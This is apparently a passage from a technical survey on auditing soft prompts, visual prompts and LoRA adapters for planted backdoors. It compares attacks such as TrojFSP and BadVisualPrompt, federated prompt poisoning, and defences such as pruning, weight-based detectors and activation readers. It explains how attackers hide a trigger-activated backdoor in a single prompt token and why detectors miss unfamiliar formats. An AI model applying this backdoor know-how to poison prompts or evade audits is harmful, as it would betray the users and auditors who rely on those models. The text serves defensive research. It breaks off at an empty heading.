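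Their test on encrypted requests is the closest to the prompt auditor's problem. Nine models refused harmful requests in plain text but complied when the requests were in a cipher. With five guesses per model, the method identified the harmful compliance 57.8% of the time, but none of its guesses mentioned the cipher, which is the trigger. Shenoy and colleagues attribute this to the training data, where the cipher's name appeared only in users' messages and never in anything the model had to write. The same is true of "cf" in a poisoned prompt's training data. If their explanation is right, a similar tool for soft prompts might report a problem but be unable to name the trigger.

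Even that report would need checking, because Shenoy and colleagues found a high rate of false positives. On models without the planted behaviours, the add-on tends to report behaviours from its training examples. A version for soft prompts would also take a lot of preparation, because each add-on works with one base model and its variants. The full training collection has 682 altered models with known behaviours, and an auditor would need a comparable collection of labelled prompts for every frozen model that customers use.

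### Tools that translate activations into text

Other tools describe what a model is representing at a given moment. In *LatentQA*, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) trained a language model to answer open-ended questions about another model's activations. Their method needs training examples with known answers, but nobody has a list of correct answers for what an activation means.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoided this problem by training two models. One turns an activation h into a text z, and the other tries to reconstruct h from z alone. Training reduces the squared distance between h and its reconstruction, so the text has to carry information about h. The trained systems recover 60% to 80% of the variation in activations. Anthropic used one in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6,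 where it helped trace a tendency to reply in the wrong language back to faulty training data.

The explanations often contain invented details. One explanation of a passage about Korean historical records named a chronicle that the passage doesn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found broad themes more reliable than specifics, and advise giving more weight to claims that recur at several positions in the text. For a poisoned prompt, the explanations would therefore be more reliable about the theme, film reviews, than about "cf", the detail the auditor most needs. Recurrence might help if the same odd claim appeared at many of the 20 prompt tokens.

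These systems also learned from activations that ordinary text produces, and a soft prompt may produce very different ones. An auditor could instead apply the systems to the user's text, after the prompt, where the activations are probably closer to those in the training data. But the backdoor may leave no trace there unless the text contains the trigger.

Work on reading activations is now moving quickly, for reasons unrelated to soft prompts. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that Anthropic's team has turned towards research that can help with safety within about 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so developers need to monitor activations directly. That reason applies to a company monitoring its own models, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have released trained systems for several popular open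 models. Anyone who trains a poisoned prompt for one of those models could therefore test it with the released system.

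## TrojFSP: a backdoor in one prompt token, and pruning as a defence

An auditor can prune a soft prompt instead of reading its tokens, keeping only those the task needs in the hope that this removes the backdoor. TrojFSP, an attack that Zheng and colleagues presented at a computational linguistics conference in June 2024, is a direct test of this defence because it puts the whole backdoor into one of 20 prompt tokens. The difficulty is finding that token without having the trigger.

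### How one token can respond to a trigger

A soft prompt adds the same vectors to every input, but one of them can affect the output only when a trigger is present because of attention, the operation that moves information between positions in a text. At each position, the model computes a query vector and takes its dot product with a key vector from every position, which gives each position a score. It then averages the value vectors of all the positions, with weights proportional to e raised to the score.

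A prompt token adds one more term to this average. Let t be the output without the prompt, v the prompt token's value vector, and a the share of attention that the prompt token receives. Then:

output = (1 − a)·t + a·v, where a = e^s / (e^s + e^s₁ + … + e^sₙ)

Here s is the prompt token's score, and s₁ to sₙ are the scores of the n input tokens.

Suppose there are ten input tokens and each scores 0, so each adds e⁰ = 1 to the sum. If the prompt token scores −2, a is 0.135/10.135, or about 0.013, and the output is almost the same as without the prompt. If it scores 5, a is 148.4/158.4, or about 0.94, and the output is nearly all v. A poisoned token could therefore have almost no effect on ordinary reviews and dominate the output on triggered ones.

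The prompt token's key is the same for every text, at least in the first layer, so its attention score can depend on the trigger only through the query. In the first layer, the query at the blank depends only on the blank and its position, so it can't reflect whether the trigger "cf" appears elsewhere. The query at "cf" does depend on the trigger, so the prompt token could change the vector at that position, and the blank could attend to the changed vector in a later layer.

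TrojFSP uses a sentence structure as its trigger, so no single word identifies it. The frozen model's earlier layers have to combine several words before any query can encode whether the trigger is present.

### The limits of this mechanism

Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023) used the same formula in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* to work out what a prompt can't do. Within one layer, the prompt multiplies the weight of every input token by the same factor, 1 − a, so if the model attends twice as much to "dull" as to "film", no prompt can change that ratio. The prompt can only push the output towards v, by an amount that depends on the input.

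With 20 prompt tokens, the push is a mixture of 20 value vectors and could in theory point in many directions. But Petrov and colleagues found that the model divides its attention among the prompt tokens in nearly the same proportions whatever the input.

They tested the consequences on very small models. A one-layer model trained to sort ten digits into ascending order did so with 91% accuracy. Retraining all its weights to sort in descending order gave 85% accuracy, but a learned prefix gave 0%. Prefixes did much better at bringing out skills that a model already had. Another small model, trained on four tasks, got each right about a quarter of the time when nothing indicated which one to do. With a prefix for the task, it was right at least 90% of the time.

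From results like these, Petrov and colleagues conclude that prompts cannot steer a model towards new adversarial behaviours. This offers little protection against backdoors, because classifying a review as positive isn't a new behaviour. The theory does suggest that a trigger must be something the frozen model can already distinguish. An attacker can easily meet that condition, since "cf" has its own embedding and a language model already uses grammar to process ordinary text.

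The restriction on attention also applies only within a single layer. *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) states this as a theorem ("A prefix is a gate") and notes that prefixes at lower layers change the queries, keys and values of higher ones. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) found that prefix tuning can change a language model's attention patterns significantly, and that longer prefixes change them more. This is compatible with the theory, since Petrov and colleagues also show that a prefix in one layer can alter attention in the next. But it means an auditor may not be able to remove a backdoor by deleting one direction, because the poisoned token's effect may lie along a single direction in the first layer and become much more complicated in higher layers.

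In RoBERTa and in the part of T5 that reads the input, prompt tokens and text tokens attend to each other. After the first layer, the prompt tokens' keys and values therefore depend on the input, and a trigger can change the poisoned token's own vectors. As in the LLaMA models, the prompt's vectors in GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, don't depend on the text. TrojFSP works on RoBERTa, T5 and GPT-J, so the backdoor doesn't need prompt vectors that change with the input.

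The formula may also help explain why one of Du and colleagues' backdoors became unreliable when they moved a RoBERTa prompt from short snippets to whole film reviews. With a score of 5, increasing the input from ten tokens to 300 lowers a from 0.94 to 0.33. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* notes more generally that a prefix gets a small share of attention when the input is long. Training on long reviews can compensate by raising the score, and a score of 8.4 brings a back to 0.94. This fits Du and colleagues' finding that a prompt poisoned on long reviews works well on them.

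### Putting the backdoor in one token

Zheng and colleagues consider a malicious provider who trains a 20-token prompt on a customer's dataset of only 16 examples per class. A paraphrasing model adds the trigger by rewriting a text to fit a particular grammatical template, so the text contains no odd words. Zheng and colleagues argue that ONION, a defence that removes suspicious words from the user's text, doesn't work against this kind of trigger, but they don't report testing it.

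The attacker ranks the 20 tokens by how much the ordinary task depends on them. To get the ranking, imagine multiplying each prompt token pᵢ by a number γᵢ that is normally 1. The token's importance is

Iᵢ = average over texts x of |∂L(x)/∂γᵢ|

where L is the model's error on the ordinary task. In words, it is how strongly the error responds when someone makes the token slightly larger or smaller. The attacker trains the backdoor into the token with the lowest importance and leaves the other 19 alone. An extra term in the training objective rewards low attention to this token on clean text and high attention on triggered text.

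The table gives results for the film reviews of SST-2, in percent, averaged over five runs.

| Model | Clean accuracy, clean prompt | Clean accuracy, poisoned prompt | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-Large | 78.1 | 77.5 | 99.3 |
| T5-Base | 81.0 | 79.7 | 99.6 |
| GPT-J | 75.5 | 73.2 | 98.6 |

Across five datasets and these three models, the attack success rate was always at least 97.3%, and the poisoned prompt lost at most 3.1 points of clean accuracy. The customer would have trouble noticing such losses, since the reported spread between runs of the same method on SST-2 is about two to three points.

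Zheng and colleagues also varied the number of poisoned tokens in the RoBERTa-Large prompt.

| Poisoned tokens, out of 20 | Clean accuracy (%) | Attack success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77.5 | 99.3 |
| 2 | 76.7 | 100.0 |
| 8 | 75.2 | 99.2 |
| 12 | 69.9 | 100.0 |
| 16 | 64.3 | 99.2 |
| 20 | 64.2 | 100.0 |

Du and colleagues had already found that one token is enough for the backdoor. Using more mainly lowers accuracy, which Zheng and colleagues attribute to overfitting. In RoBERTa-Large, each token is a vector of 1,024 numbers, so an attacker who trains all 20 tokens adjusts 20,480 numbers to fit 32 reviews and their triggered copies. With so many adjustable numbers, the prompt can fit the training reviews without generalising to others. When Zheng and colleagues trained a backdoor into all 20 tokens, the loss on test reviews was 50% to 85% higher than on training reviews. Training one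 token adjusts only 1,024 numbers and preserves the other 19 tokens' contribution to the ordinary task.

The poisoned examples must also make the overfitting worse, because the clean prompt has the same 20 trained tokens and learns from the same few reviews, yet reaches 78.1%. A plausible reason is that a triggered negative review keeps its negative meaning but is labelled "positive". If the prompt doesn't learn to treat the sentence structure as the trigger, it learns from these examples that negative reviews are sometimes positive.

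Spreading a backdoor over 20 tokens doesn't always harm accuracy much. Du and colleagues did so with about 60,000 reviews, and accuracy fell by a point or less. Only an attacker with very little data has a good reason to use one token, so an auditor shouldn't expect every poisoned prompt to look like TrojFSP's.

The auditor also should not assume that every backdoor works by attracting attention when the trigger appears. Zheng and colleagues found that a poisoned prompt trained without the attention term received similar attention on clean and triggered text. A one-token backdoor trained without the term still had a 93.5% attack success rate, with 75.1% clean accuracy. Adding the term improved both figures.

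Such a backdoor could work by adding the effects of the poisoned token and the trigger. Suppose a review counts as positive when its score for "great" exceeds 5. If the poisoned token always adds 3 and the trigger adds another 3 through the frozen model's own layers, only the two together exceed 5. This example is simplified, and nobody has shown that these prompts work this way. If they do, an auditor who looks only for sudden changes in attention would miss the backdoor.

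### Pruning as a defence

Zheng and colleagues propose a defence against their own attack. The user prunes the prompt by deleting tokens with low importance, and doesn't need to know the trigger or even whether there is a backdoor. The table gives their results in percent.

| Model | Clean accuracy, before → after | Attack success rate, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-Large | 77.5 → 73.7 | 99.3 → 40.9 |
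| T5-Base | 79.7 → 75.9 | 99.6 → 53.1 |

Pruning weakens the backdoor, but a trigger that works 41% or 53% of the time is still useful to an attacker, who can often try more than once. Some of these successes are probably errors the model would make even without the trigger.

Zheng and colleagues don't report the attack success rate of a clean prompt. If errors are equally common in both classes and the trigger doesn't affect a clean prompt, that rate would equal the prompt's error rate, about 22% on RoBERTa-Large and 19% on T5. By this rough estimate, pruning removed three quarters of the backdoor's effect on RoBERTa-Large and somewhat under three fifths on T5.

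They explain the rest by saying that a token's importance varies with the input, so the defender may delete other tokens and keep the poisoned one. This can happen because the importance formula averages over whatever texts the defender chooses. The poisoned token's importance should be low on clean reviews, where the model mostly ignores it, and high on triggered ones. A defender whose sample happened to contain many triggered reviews would therefore keep it as one of the most useful tokens.

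A defender with only clean reviews is in a better position. The attacker picked the token for its low importance and then trained the model to ignore it on clean text, so it should still rank near the bottom. This may be why pruning works as well as it does. But other tokens may rank there too, and with only a few dozen reviews, the order among them could easily depend on which reviews the defender has.

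The paper doesn't state how many tokens the defender deleted or which texts they used to measure the tokens' importance. The ordinary task hardly depends on the poisoned token, so deleting it alone should barely reduce clean accuracy. Both models' clean accuracy fell by 3.8 points, which suggests that the defender also deleted tokens that the task depended on.

In this scenario, pruning is also worse than training a new prompt. The customer still has 16 labelled examples per class, and a clean prompt trained on that amount of data scores 78.1% on RoBERTa-Large and 81.0% on T5. The pruned prompts score 73.7% and 75.9%, and still contain much of the backdoor.

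The importance score depends on the model's error, so computing it requires the right answer for each text. This makes pruning less attractive to someone who downloaded a prompt and has no labelled data. That user could substitute the prompted model's own answers, which would usually be right on clean text, but Zheng and colleagues didn't test this.

### Why the attacker's choice doesn't give the auditor a location

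The attacker knows where the backdoor is because they chose the token. An auditor without the trigger can only measure clean accuracy, and a small dataset makes that measurement coarse. With 32 labelled reviews, each review changes accuracy by about three percentage points, so the auditor can't tell a token that contributes one point from one that contributes nothing. More reviews would let the auditor detect smaller differences, but clean accuracy still wouldn't distinguish a poisoned token from a harmless one that the task doesn't need.

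Clean prompts seem to have many tokens like that. *XPrompt* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) trained ordinary 20-token prompts for T5 and pruned them using the same importance score. It deleted whole tokens first, then pieces of the remaining tokens, each a sixteenth of a vector, and retrained what was left.

On the 3-billion-parameter T5, the share of the prompt kept after pruning ranged from 1.25% to 71.25% across seven tasks. The lowest figure was for RTE, one of the sentence-pair datasets on which Du and colleagues tested their attack. The pruned RTE prompt had only 512 numbers, a quarter as many as one token has.

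Accuracy on RTE rose from 89.2% to 92.8% after pruning. Deleting whole tokens without the finer pruning gave 92.4%, or nine more correct answers out of 277 than the unpruned prompt. Some of this gain may come from selection, because Ma and colleagues searched over nine levels of pruning and reported results on the validation data, using the best saved version of each prompt. Even without any gain, the result would show that a small part of an ordinary prompt can be enough for the task.

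It doesn't show that the auditor can delete the rest at no cost, since Ma and colleagues retrained the remaining part.

The importance score is informative, because when Ma and colleagues kept the low-scoring parts instead of the high-scoring ones, the retrained prompts did much worse, and worse than prompts pruned at random. They interpret a low score as a sign that a token contributes little or even does harm. The formula doesn't support the claim about harm, because it takes the absolute value and so discards the difference between helping and hurting. A token that seriously damaged performance on the ordinary task could score high. A low score shows only that the error barely responds to small changes in the token, which is true of both a token that does nothing and a well-hidden backdoor.

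Later work suggests that such redundancy is common. *A Survey on Prompt Tuning* (2025) repeats XPrompt's finding that tokens contribute unequally and that some may do harm. *E^2VPT* (2023) applies the same two-step pruning to image models, using learned vectors that act like prompt tokens. *Do We Really Need a Large Number of Visual Prompts?* (2023) ranks such vectors by importance, keeps the highest-scoring ones and trains them further. About 30% of the vectors are enough to maintain accuracy, but the pruned prompts lose some accuracy without the further training. Neither image paper concerns backdoors, and pruning a pattern of pixels is a different problem.

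An auditor might find six tokens out of 20 that the task seems not to need, one of which is poisoned. Deleting one of the six at random has a one-in-six chance of removing the backdoor. Deleting all six removes it, but may reduce accuracy more than testing each token separately suggested. For example, if two tokens do the same job, the prompt can lose either one without harm but not both. An attacker who expected pruning could also tie the backdoor to tokens that the task does need.

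To do better, the auditor needs evidence other than importance. A TrojFSP token is supposed to push the output towards the target class once it gets enough attention, so the auditor could artificially raise the attention to each prompt token on clean reviews and check whether any token sends nearly every review into the same class. This test doesn't require the trigger, but Zheng and colleagues didn't try it. An ordinary token might also favour one class, so the auditor would need clean prompts for comparison, and the test might miss a backdoor that works by addition.

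Another option is to monitor the prompt in use. In *All You Need is One*, Liu, Liang and colleagues (2025) examined attention on RTE in T5-Base with ten learned vectors at each layer. The vectors attended mostly to each other and interacted little with the text. If that is typical, a text that draws strong attention to one prompt token would be unusual, and a monitor could flag both the text and the token. But Liu and colleagues averaged over all layers and attention heads (the parallel units that each compute their own attention), which could have hidden strong interactions in a few heads. A monitor also couldn't detect the backdoor until somebody used the trigger, so it can't help a customer decide whether to accept the prompt.

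## BadVisualPrompt: a classifier that inspects the prompt itself

An auditor with a collection of prompts known to be clean or poisoned can train a classifier to tell them apart, without specifying in advance how they differ. Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) did this with visual prompts in *Prompt Backdoors in Visual Prompt Learning*, and their classifier labeled every test prompt correctly. The classifier takes only the prompt as input, so using it doesn't require running the frozen model or knowing the suspect prompt's trigger.

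### A border of pixels as a prompt

The frozen models in this work take images of 224 by 224 pixels. The user enlarges each picture to that size and adds the visual prompt, a learned border 30 pixels wide. The border has 23,280 pixels with three colour values each, or 69,840 numbers in total, four to five times as many as a 20-token prompt for BERT.

One of the models is a ResNet, an image classifier with a thousand classes. Huang and colleagues match its classes to the user's by number. For example, class 1 in CIFAR10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, is "automobile", so the user reads the ResNet's class 1 as "automobile". Training therefore has to find a border that makes the ResNet output class 1 when given a picture of a car. This works only moderately well. With a clean prompt, the ResNet classifies 55% of CIFAR10 images correctly, while CLIP, which compares pictures with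 written class descriptions, gets 93%.

The BadVisualPrompt attack trains the border much as PPT trains a soft prompt. The trigger is a small black-and-white patch in the bottom right corner of the image. With 5% of the images poisoned, the attack success rate was at least 99.5% in all 12 combinations of four models and three datasets. Clean accuracy fell by 3.2 points in one combination and by at most 1.2 points in the others.

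The trigger's position matters here, whereas "cf" worked anywhere in a review. On ResNet, a patch touching the border succeeded almost every time, but the success rate fell to 84% when the patch was 26 pixels from the border and 18% at 54 pixels. CLIP showed no such drop. A plausible reason is that ResNet combines neighbouring pixels first, while CLIP's image model uses attention, which links distant parts of the picture from the first layer. Attackers can partly overcome the limit by training the patch's pattern along with the border. With this method, the success rate for a patch in the centre of the image was 62% on ResNet and more than 92% on the other three models.

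### The detector and its results

To train a detector, Huang and colleagues made 340 backdoored prompts and 340 clean ones, all for CIFAR10 and CLIP. The backdoored prompts varied in the share of poisoned images (0.5% to 10%), the size of the trigger (one to five pixels across, before enlargement) and its position (nine places in the image). The detector is a small neural network with four convolutional layers, which slide learned filters over a picture to find local patterns. Its input is the prompt, shown as a border around an otherwise black image.

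BadVisualPrompt compares this classifier with MNTD, an older detector for backdoored models. MNTD learns a set of query images, runs the prompted model on them and classifies the output probabilities. The table gives the results for both detectors.

| Test | Backdoored prompts used for training | Prompt detector, accuracy | MNTD, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar settings | a random 60% of all 340 | 100% | 1.0 |
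| Unseen trigger positions | the 180 with the trigger at bottom right | 100% | 0.995 |

The second test is more impressive because the detector learned from triggers in one corner and recognised prompts with triggers anywhere else. Both methods also classified prompts with trained trigger patterns perfectly. In that experiment, the detectors learned from six trigger positions because one position would have provided only about 20 backdoored prompts.

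A perfect score on a few hundred prompts doesn't rule out errors. The second test included 160 clean prompts, and zero false alarms among them is compatible with an actual false-alarm rate of nearly 2%. If one uploaded prompt in a thousand were poisoned, even a 1% rate would produce about ten false alarms for every real backdoor.

It is also unclear what the detector recognises. The backdoored set includes prompts trained with a one-pixel trigger or very few poisoned images, and Huang and colleagues found that attacks generally get weaker as the trigger or the number of poisoned images shrinks. The detector still caught all such prompts in the test sets. Even a weak backdoor may leave clear traces in the prompt, or the detector may be picking up traces of training on patched images, whether or not that training produced a working backdoor.

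Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, used a control that could settle this. They look for backdoors by comparing a fine-tuned language model with the original. For each backdoored model, they trained a control model on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. One of their methods ranked the trigger as highly in the control as in the backdoored model, so it was detecting what the model had learned to read rather than a backdoor.

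The visual-prompt study does not report testing the detector on control borders trained on patched images with correct labels. If the detector flags these, it would also flag prompts from honest developers, who sometimes paste patches onto training images to make a model more robust.

The target class is another possible shortcut. It isn't among the settings that the paper lists as varying between backdoored prompts, so it was presumably "automobile" throughout. A detector could have learned to recognize borders that help push images towards that one class.

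### What the heat maps show about location

Huang and colleagues used Grad-CAM, which produces a heat map of the regions a network relied on for its decision. The detector relied on regions all around the border for clean prompts, but on only a few local regions for backdoored ones. These local regions didn't overlap with the trigger's position. The detector trained on one trigger position produced nearly the same maps as the one trained on all nine, which may be why it performed so well on unseen positions.

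The paper concludes from this that the backdoor information in the prompt is not stored around the trigger. The heat maps can't establish that, because they describe the detector, not the frozen model. A region may help distinguish the two kinds of prompt without being responsible for the backdoor. The backdoor could depend on the whole border even if only parts of it look distinctive. For triggers in the centre of the image, the lack of overlap is also trivial, since the border has no pixels there.

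Blanking the highlighted regions and measuring the attack success rate and clean accuracy again would directly test whether those regions contain the backdoor. If the attack failed and accuracy held, the backdoor would be separable from the rest of the prompt, and an auditor could remove it the same way without knowing the trigger. The paper doesn't report this experiment. Its result shows that an auditor can detect these backdoors from the prompt alone, but not where in the prompt they are.

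### Pruning pixels

The paper tests a cruder kind of removal, adapted from Fine-Pruning, which defends backdoored models by deleting neurons that are mostly inactive on clean data. Huang and colleagues instead deleted the border pixels with the smallest absolute values. On the three models other than CLIP, the attack success rate fell substantially only after they removed more than 70% of the pixels, and by then clean accuracy was also falling sharply.

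This is weaker evidence against separability than it looks. A pixel with a value near zero changes the image very little, so it probably matters little to either the task or the backdoor. Deleting the smallest values first should preserve both functions for a long time and then damage both at once, whether or not they depend on the same pixels. Zheng and colleagues' token pruning, by contrast, ranked tokens by their importance to the ordinary task.

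CLIP stayed accurate even after every pixel of the prompt was deleted, because it can classify these images from the written descriptions alone. The user can therefore remove the backdoor by throwing the prompt away, though this also discards the useful part of the prompt. The detector has been shown to work only on CLIP prompts, which users hardly need, so its perfect score is less impressive.

### The other defences

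Neural Cleanse, a trigger inversion method, looks for a class that the model can be made to predict with unusually small changes to images. At its recommended threshold, it missed many backdoored prompts on three models and raised many false alarms on CLIP. A later inversion method works on prompt-tuned CLIP, however. SentiNet and STRIP instead screen each image for signs of a trigger. SentiNet missed 35% of triggered images on CLIP, while STRIP missed at most 1.4% on any model and rejected fewer than 4% of clean images. But STRIP relies on the trigger having a strong effect, and it missed 87% of triggered images when the attack on ResNet was weaker.

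Huang and colleagues also tried DAPAS, which trains a network to clean up each image before classification. It cut the attack success rate to below 5% on every model, but clean accuracy on ResNet fell from 54% to 17%.

### Who could train the detector

Huang and colleagues consider their own detector impractical because it needs about 60 training prompts before its performance is good and stable. A customer who could train 60 prompts wouldn't need to pay someone else to train one. This objection is fair for an individual user, but a repository host could train the detector once and apply it to every upload.

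The computing time wouldn't stop a host. Huang and colleagues report about seven hours to train one CIFAR10 prompt, so 60 prompts take 420 hours, or a little over two days on their eight GPUs if each prompt occupies one. Yang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *BadBone*, measured 29 seconds per pass through the training images on a single GPU, using a smaller ResNet and half of CIFAR10's training images. At the usual 100 passes, one prompt takes 49 minutes and 60 prompts take about two days.

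The harder problem is that a repository contains prompts for many tasks, and the paper doesn't show that a detector trained on CIFAR10 prompts works on prompts for satellite images. The detector is worth having only if it works across many tasks, because if each task needed its own 60 training prompts, it would be far less work for the host to train one clean prompt for the task and offer that instead.

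The host must also guess which attacks to include among its training prompts. It might avoid this by training the classifier only on clean prompts and flagging anything unlike them. Huang and colleagues plotted the prompts in two dimensions and found the clean ones tightly clustered, with the backdoored ones around them. Such plots can distort distances, and a clean prompt for an unfamiliar task might fall outside the cluster too.

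In the paper's scenario, the provider sends the prompt straight to the customer, so a host can't help. The customer would need an outside auditor with a suitable detector.

### Unfamiliar attacks, tasks and models

The unseen cases in Huang and colleagues' test differ from the training prompts mainly in the trigger's position. The frozen model, dataset and border shape are the same. Research on LoRA offers much better evidence about how such detectors handle cases that are really new, because it uses far larger collections of LoRA files, usually called adapters.

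*PEFTGuard* (Sun, Cong and colleagues, 2024) introduced a collection of 13,300 clean and backdoored adapters, covering LoRA and four of its variants but no soft prompts. Its detector resembles the one for visual prompts. It takes the adapter's changes to two weight matrices in each layer, stacks them like the colour channels of a picture, and classifies the stack with a convolutional network. The detector was at least 98% accurate on attacks it had trained on. Training on as few as 100 adapters gave 97% accuracy, so visual prompts are not the only case where a detector needs dozens of examples.

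Accuracy fell sharply on attacks the detector hadn't seen. Sun and colleagues trained it on each of four attacks on a news dataset and tested it on the other three. In 11 of the 12 pairings, accuracy was between 50% and 64%, compared with 50% for guessing. Yet AUROC in these tests ranged from 0.66 to 0.99, so the detector often gave backdoored adapters higher scores than clean ones, but its cut-off was in the wrong place. An auditor facing a new attack has no labelled examples to use in adjusting the cut-off. Training on three attacks and averaging several classifiers raised accuracy on the fourth to between 90% and 95%.

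Newer methods replace the raw weights with a few summary statistics. LoRA adds a matrix ΔW to each weight matrix it modifies. Any matrix can be split into channels, each of which maps one input direction to one output direction with a strength called a singular value. The strongest channel has 90% of the total strength if the singular values are 9, 0.5 and 0.5, but 40% if they are 4, 3 and 3. A backdoor is a simple rule linking a trigger to a response, so one might expect it to concentrate the change in a few strong channels.

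Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, computed five statistics of this sort for each of four matrices in one layer. A simple classifier using these 20 numbers correctly classified all 100 test adapters for each of three model families. Each family needed its own detector, calibrated on 500 labelled adapters. When they pooled the families, they found no signature that all poisoned adapters shared.

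*Z-PEFT* (Pitzalis, Shenaj and colleagues, 2026) computes similar statistics for every layer and attention head, and tests its detector on unfamiliar cases. The table shows how much the detector's performance depends on what is unfamiliar about each case.

| What was new to the detector | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Nothing but the individual adapters | 0.999 |
| The size of the LoRA matrices (worst of nine tests) | 0.960 |
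| The attack, on news articles (average of four) | 0.943 |
| The attack, on instructions to a chatbot | 0.635 |
| The variant of LoRA (AdaLoRA, the worst of five) | 0.263 |

On the news attacks, PEFTGuard's detector averaged 0.840, though Pitzalis and colleagues stopped its training after 24 hours. Their version of the 20-number method averaged 0.468. That score is weak evidence about how well the method generalises, because the collection contains only two of the four matrices the method was designed for, and their version scored close to chance even on attacks it had trained on.

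The AdaLoRA result is worse than guessing, since the detector usually scored backdoored adapters as less suspicious than clean ones. PEFTGuard's detector, trained on ordinary LoRA, had an AUROC of 0.000 on AdaLoRA, so every backdoored adapter scored below every clean one. Both detectors were near perfect when their training included AdaLoRA adapters. The backdoors were therefore detectable, but training on a different format led the detectors to rank backdoored adapters below clean ones. Changing a visual prompt from a border to a single square patch, another common shape, could have a similar effect.

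Poisoning can also be harder to detect from the weights of adapters for a larger base model. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, one weight statistic separated clean and poisoned adapters perfectly on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, but its AUROC was only about 0.65 on a 7-billion-parameter model from the same series, where the random seed used in training changed the statistic more than the poisoning did. A behavioural test transferred better. It puts various phrases in front of ordinary inputs and looks for any that change the answers unusually often. With its threshold unchanged, it flagged all six poisoned adapters tested on the larger model and passed the one clean adapter.

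Reading outputs doesn't always generalise better. MNTD did almost as well as the prompt detector on visual prompts, but Sun and colleagues found that it was right only 51% of the time on instruction-following adapters. Yang and colleagues' attack puts the backdoor in the frozen image model, where it stays inactive until the user trains an ordinary prompt. MNTD, Neural Cleanse and four other defences were largely ineffective against this attack.

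The 100% result supports only the claim that a detector can recognise prompts made by a known attack, for a known model and task, even when the trigger's position changes. The LoRA results suggest that training on several attacks would help a detector recognise some new ones. They give little reason to trust a detector that labels a prompt clean if the prompt has a new format or was made for a new model.

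### Why the LoRA statistics don't fit a soft prompt

The singular values of a soft prompt mean something different from those of an adapter's ΔW. ΔW turns inputs into outputs, so a dominant singular value means the adapter responds strongly to one kind of input. A prompt is itself an input, and when a 20-token prompt is arranged as a 20 × 768 matrix, its singular values depend only on the vectors' lengths and how similar their directions are. Twenty nearly identical vectors would have one dominant singular value whether or not they contained a backdoor.

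There is also much less structure to compare. For a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, Z-PEFT produces three sets of 16 statistics for each of 32 attention heads in each of 32 layers, or about 49,000 numbers. A basic soft prompt has no layers or heads of its own. If the backdoor were confined to one token, as in TrojFSP, the auditor would have a single vector to examine, and its only singular value is its length.

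Another difference is that ΔW in standard LoRA is zero before training, so everything in it comes from training, whereas a soft prompt may keep some of its random starting values as noise. A soft prompt also lacks the clean original needed for a repair that worked well on LoRA. Sun and colleagues blended a backdoored model's weights with the original model's and trained on clean data, which cut the attack success rate from 100% to 7.2% and lowered accuracy by less than one point.

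A classifier that uses the raw values, like Huang and colleagues', avoids the problem of choosing statistics, but the visual prompt may have been an unusually easy case. Each pixel of the border has a fixed place in the image and is related to its neighbours, and convolutional networks are built to exploit this. Neighbouring numbers in a soft prompt's word-like vectors have no such relation. Two clean training runs may also put the same function in different tokens, so token 7 of one prompt need not correspond to token 7 of another.

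An auditor could give a text prompt more comparable structure by running the frozen model on it and collecting the key and value vectors from every layer and head. In LLaMA-type models, this would require neither the trigger nor labelled data, but training a classifier on the vectors would still require clean and poisoned prompts for the same model.

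## SABRE-FL and LMSanitator: looking for the backdoor in internal activations

A backdoor can change the frozen model's answer only by changing some of the activations that lead to it. An auditor who can't interpret a prompt's numbers can therefore look in the activations for a pattern that triggers produce. SABRE-FL does this with an image model, and LMSanitator does it with language models. Both work fairly well for their intended purposes, but neither was designed to judge a finished soft prompt.

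### Prompts trained by many users

In federated prompt learning, several parties train one prompt together without sharing their data. Hospitals might do this with scans they aren't allowed to pool. A server sends the current prompt to each party, called a client, which trains it further on its own labelled images and sends it back. The server then averages the returned prompts, and the process repeats for many rounds. The model itself, usually CLIP, stays frozen.

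Averaging dilutes an attack. If a quarter of the clients are malicious, the new shared prompt is ¾h + ¼m, where h is the average honest prompt and m the average malicious one, so the malicious change is reduced to a quarter of its size. But the attackers can submit malicious prompts again in every round, and every honest client uses the resulting shared prompt.

*SABRE-FL* (Khan, Chandio and Anwar, 2025) tested such an attack with a quarter of the clients malicious. These clients add faint noise to some of their images, relabel those images as the target class and train on them. They optimise the noise to move CLIP's vector for each image towards the vector for the target class. The table gives the attack success rate in percent, without a defence and with each of five defences.

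| Defence | Flowers | Pets | DTD (textures) | Aircraft | Food101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.7 | 16.3 | 34.8 | 93.9 | 20.6 |
| Trimmed mean | 12.3 | 5.6 | 31.0 | 83.1 | 6.4 |
| Median | 10.4 | 5.3 | 28.1 | 79.4 | 5.5 |
| Norm bounding | 22.0 | 22.5 | 37.5 | 86.2 | 17.2 |
| FLAME | 3.8 | 7.8 | 8.7 | 16.4 | 3.2 |
| SABRE-FL | 1.1 | 4.4 | 6.8 | 7.6 | 1.9 |

The undefended attack lowered clean accuracy by at most three points, but its success rate varied widely between datasets. A similar attack succeeds nearly 100% of the time when one attacker controls all the training, and Khan, Chandio and Anwar attribute the difference to averaging. Averaging doesn't explain why Aircraft was so much easier to attack than Pets. A plausible reason is that CLIP separates the 100 aircraft models poorly. It classifies only 33% of clean aircraft images correctly, against 94% for pets, and when classes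 lie close together, a small change is enough to move an image from one to another.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) got higher success rates in *BadPromptFL* with a similar attack in which the malicious clients privately share one trigger. With a recent type of CLIP image encoder and different classes on each client, success ranged from 68% on Pets to 99.5% on EuroSAT, a set of satellite images. Pets was the hardest of the eight datasets in all four settings, which fits the explanation above.

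### What SABRE-FL's detector reads

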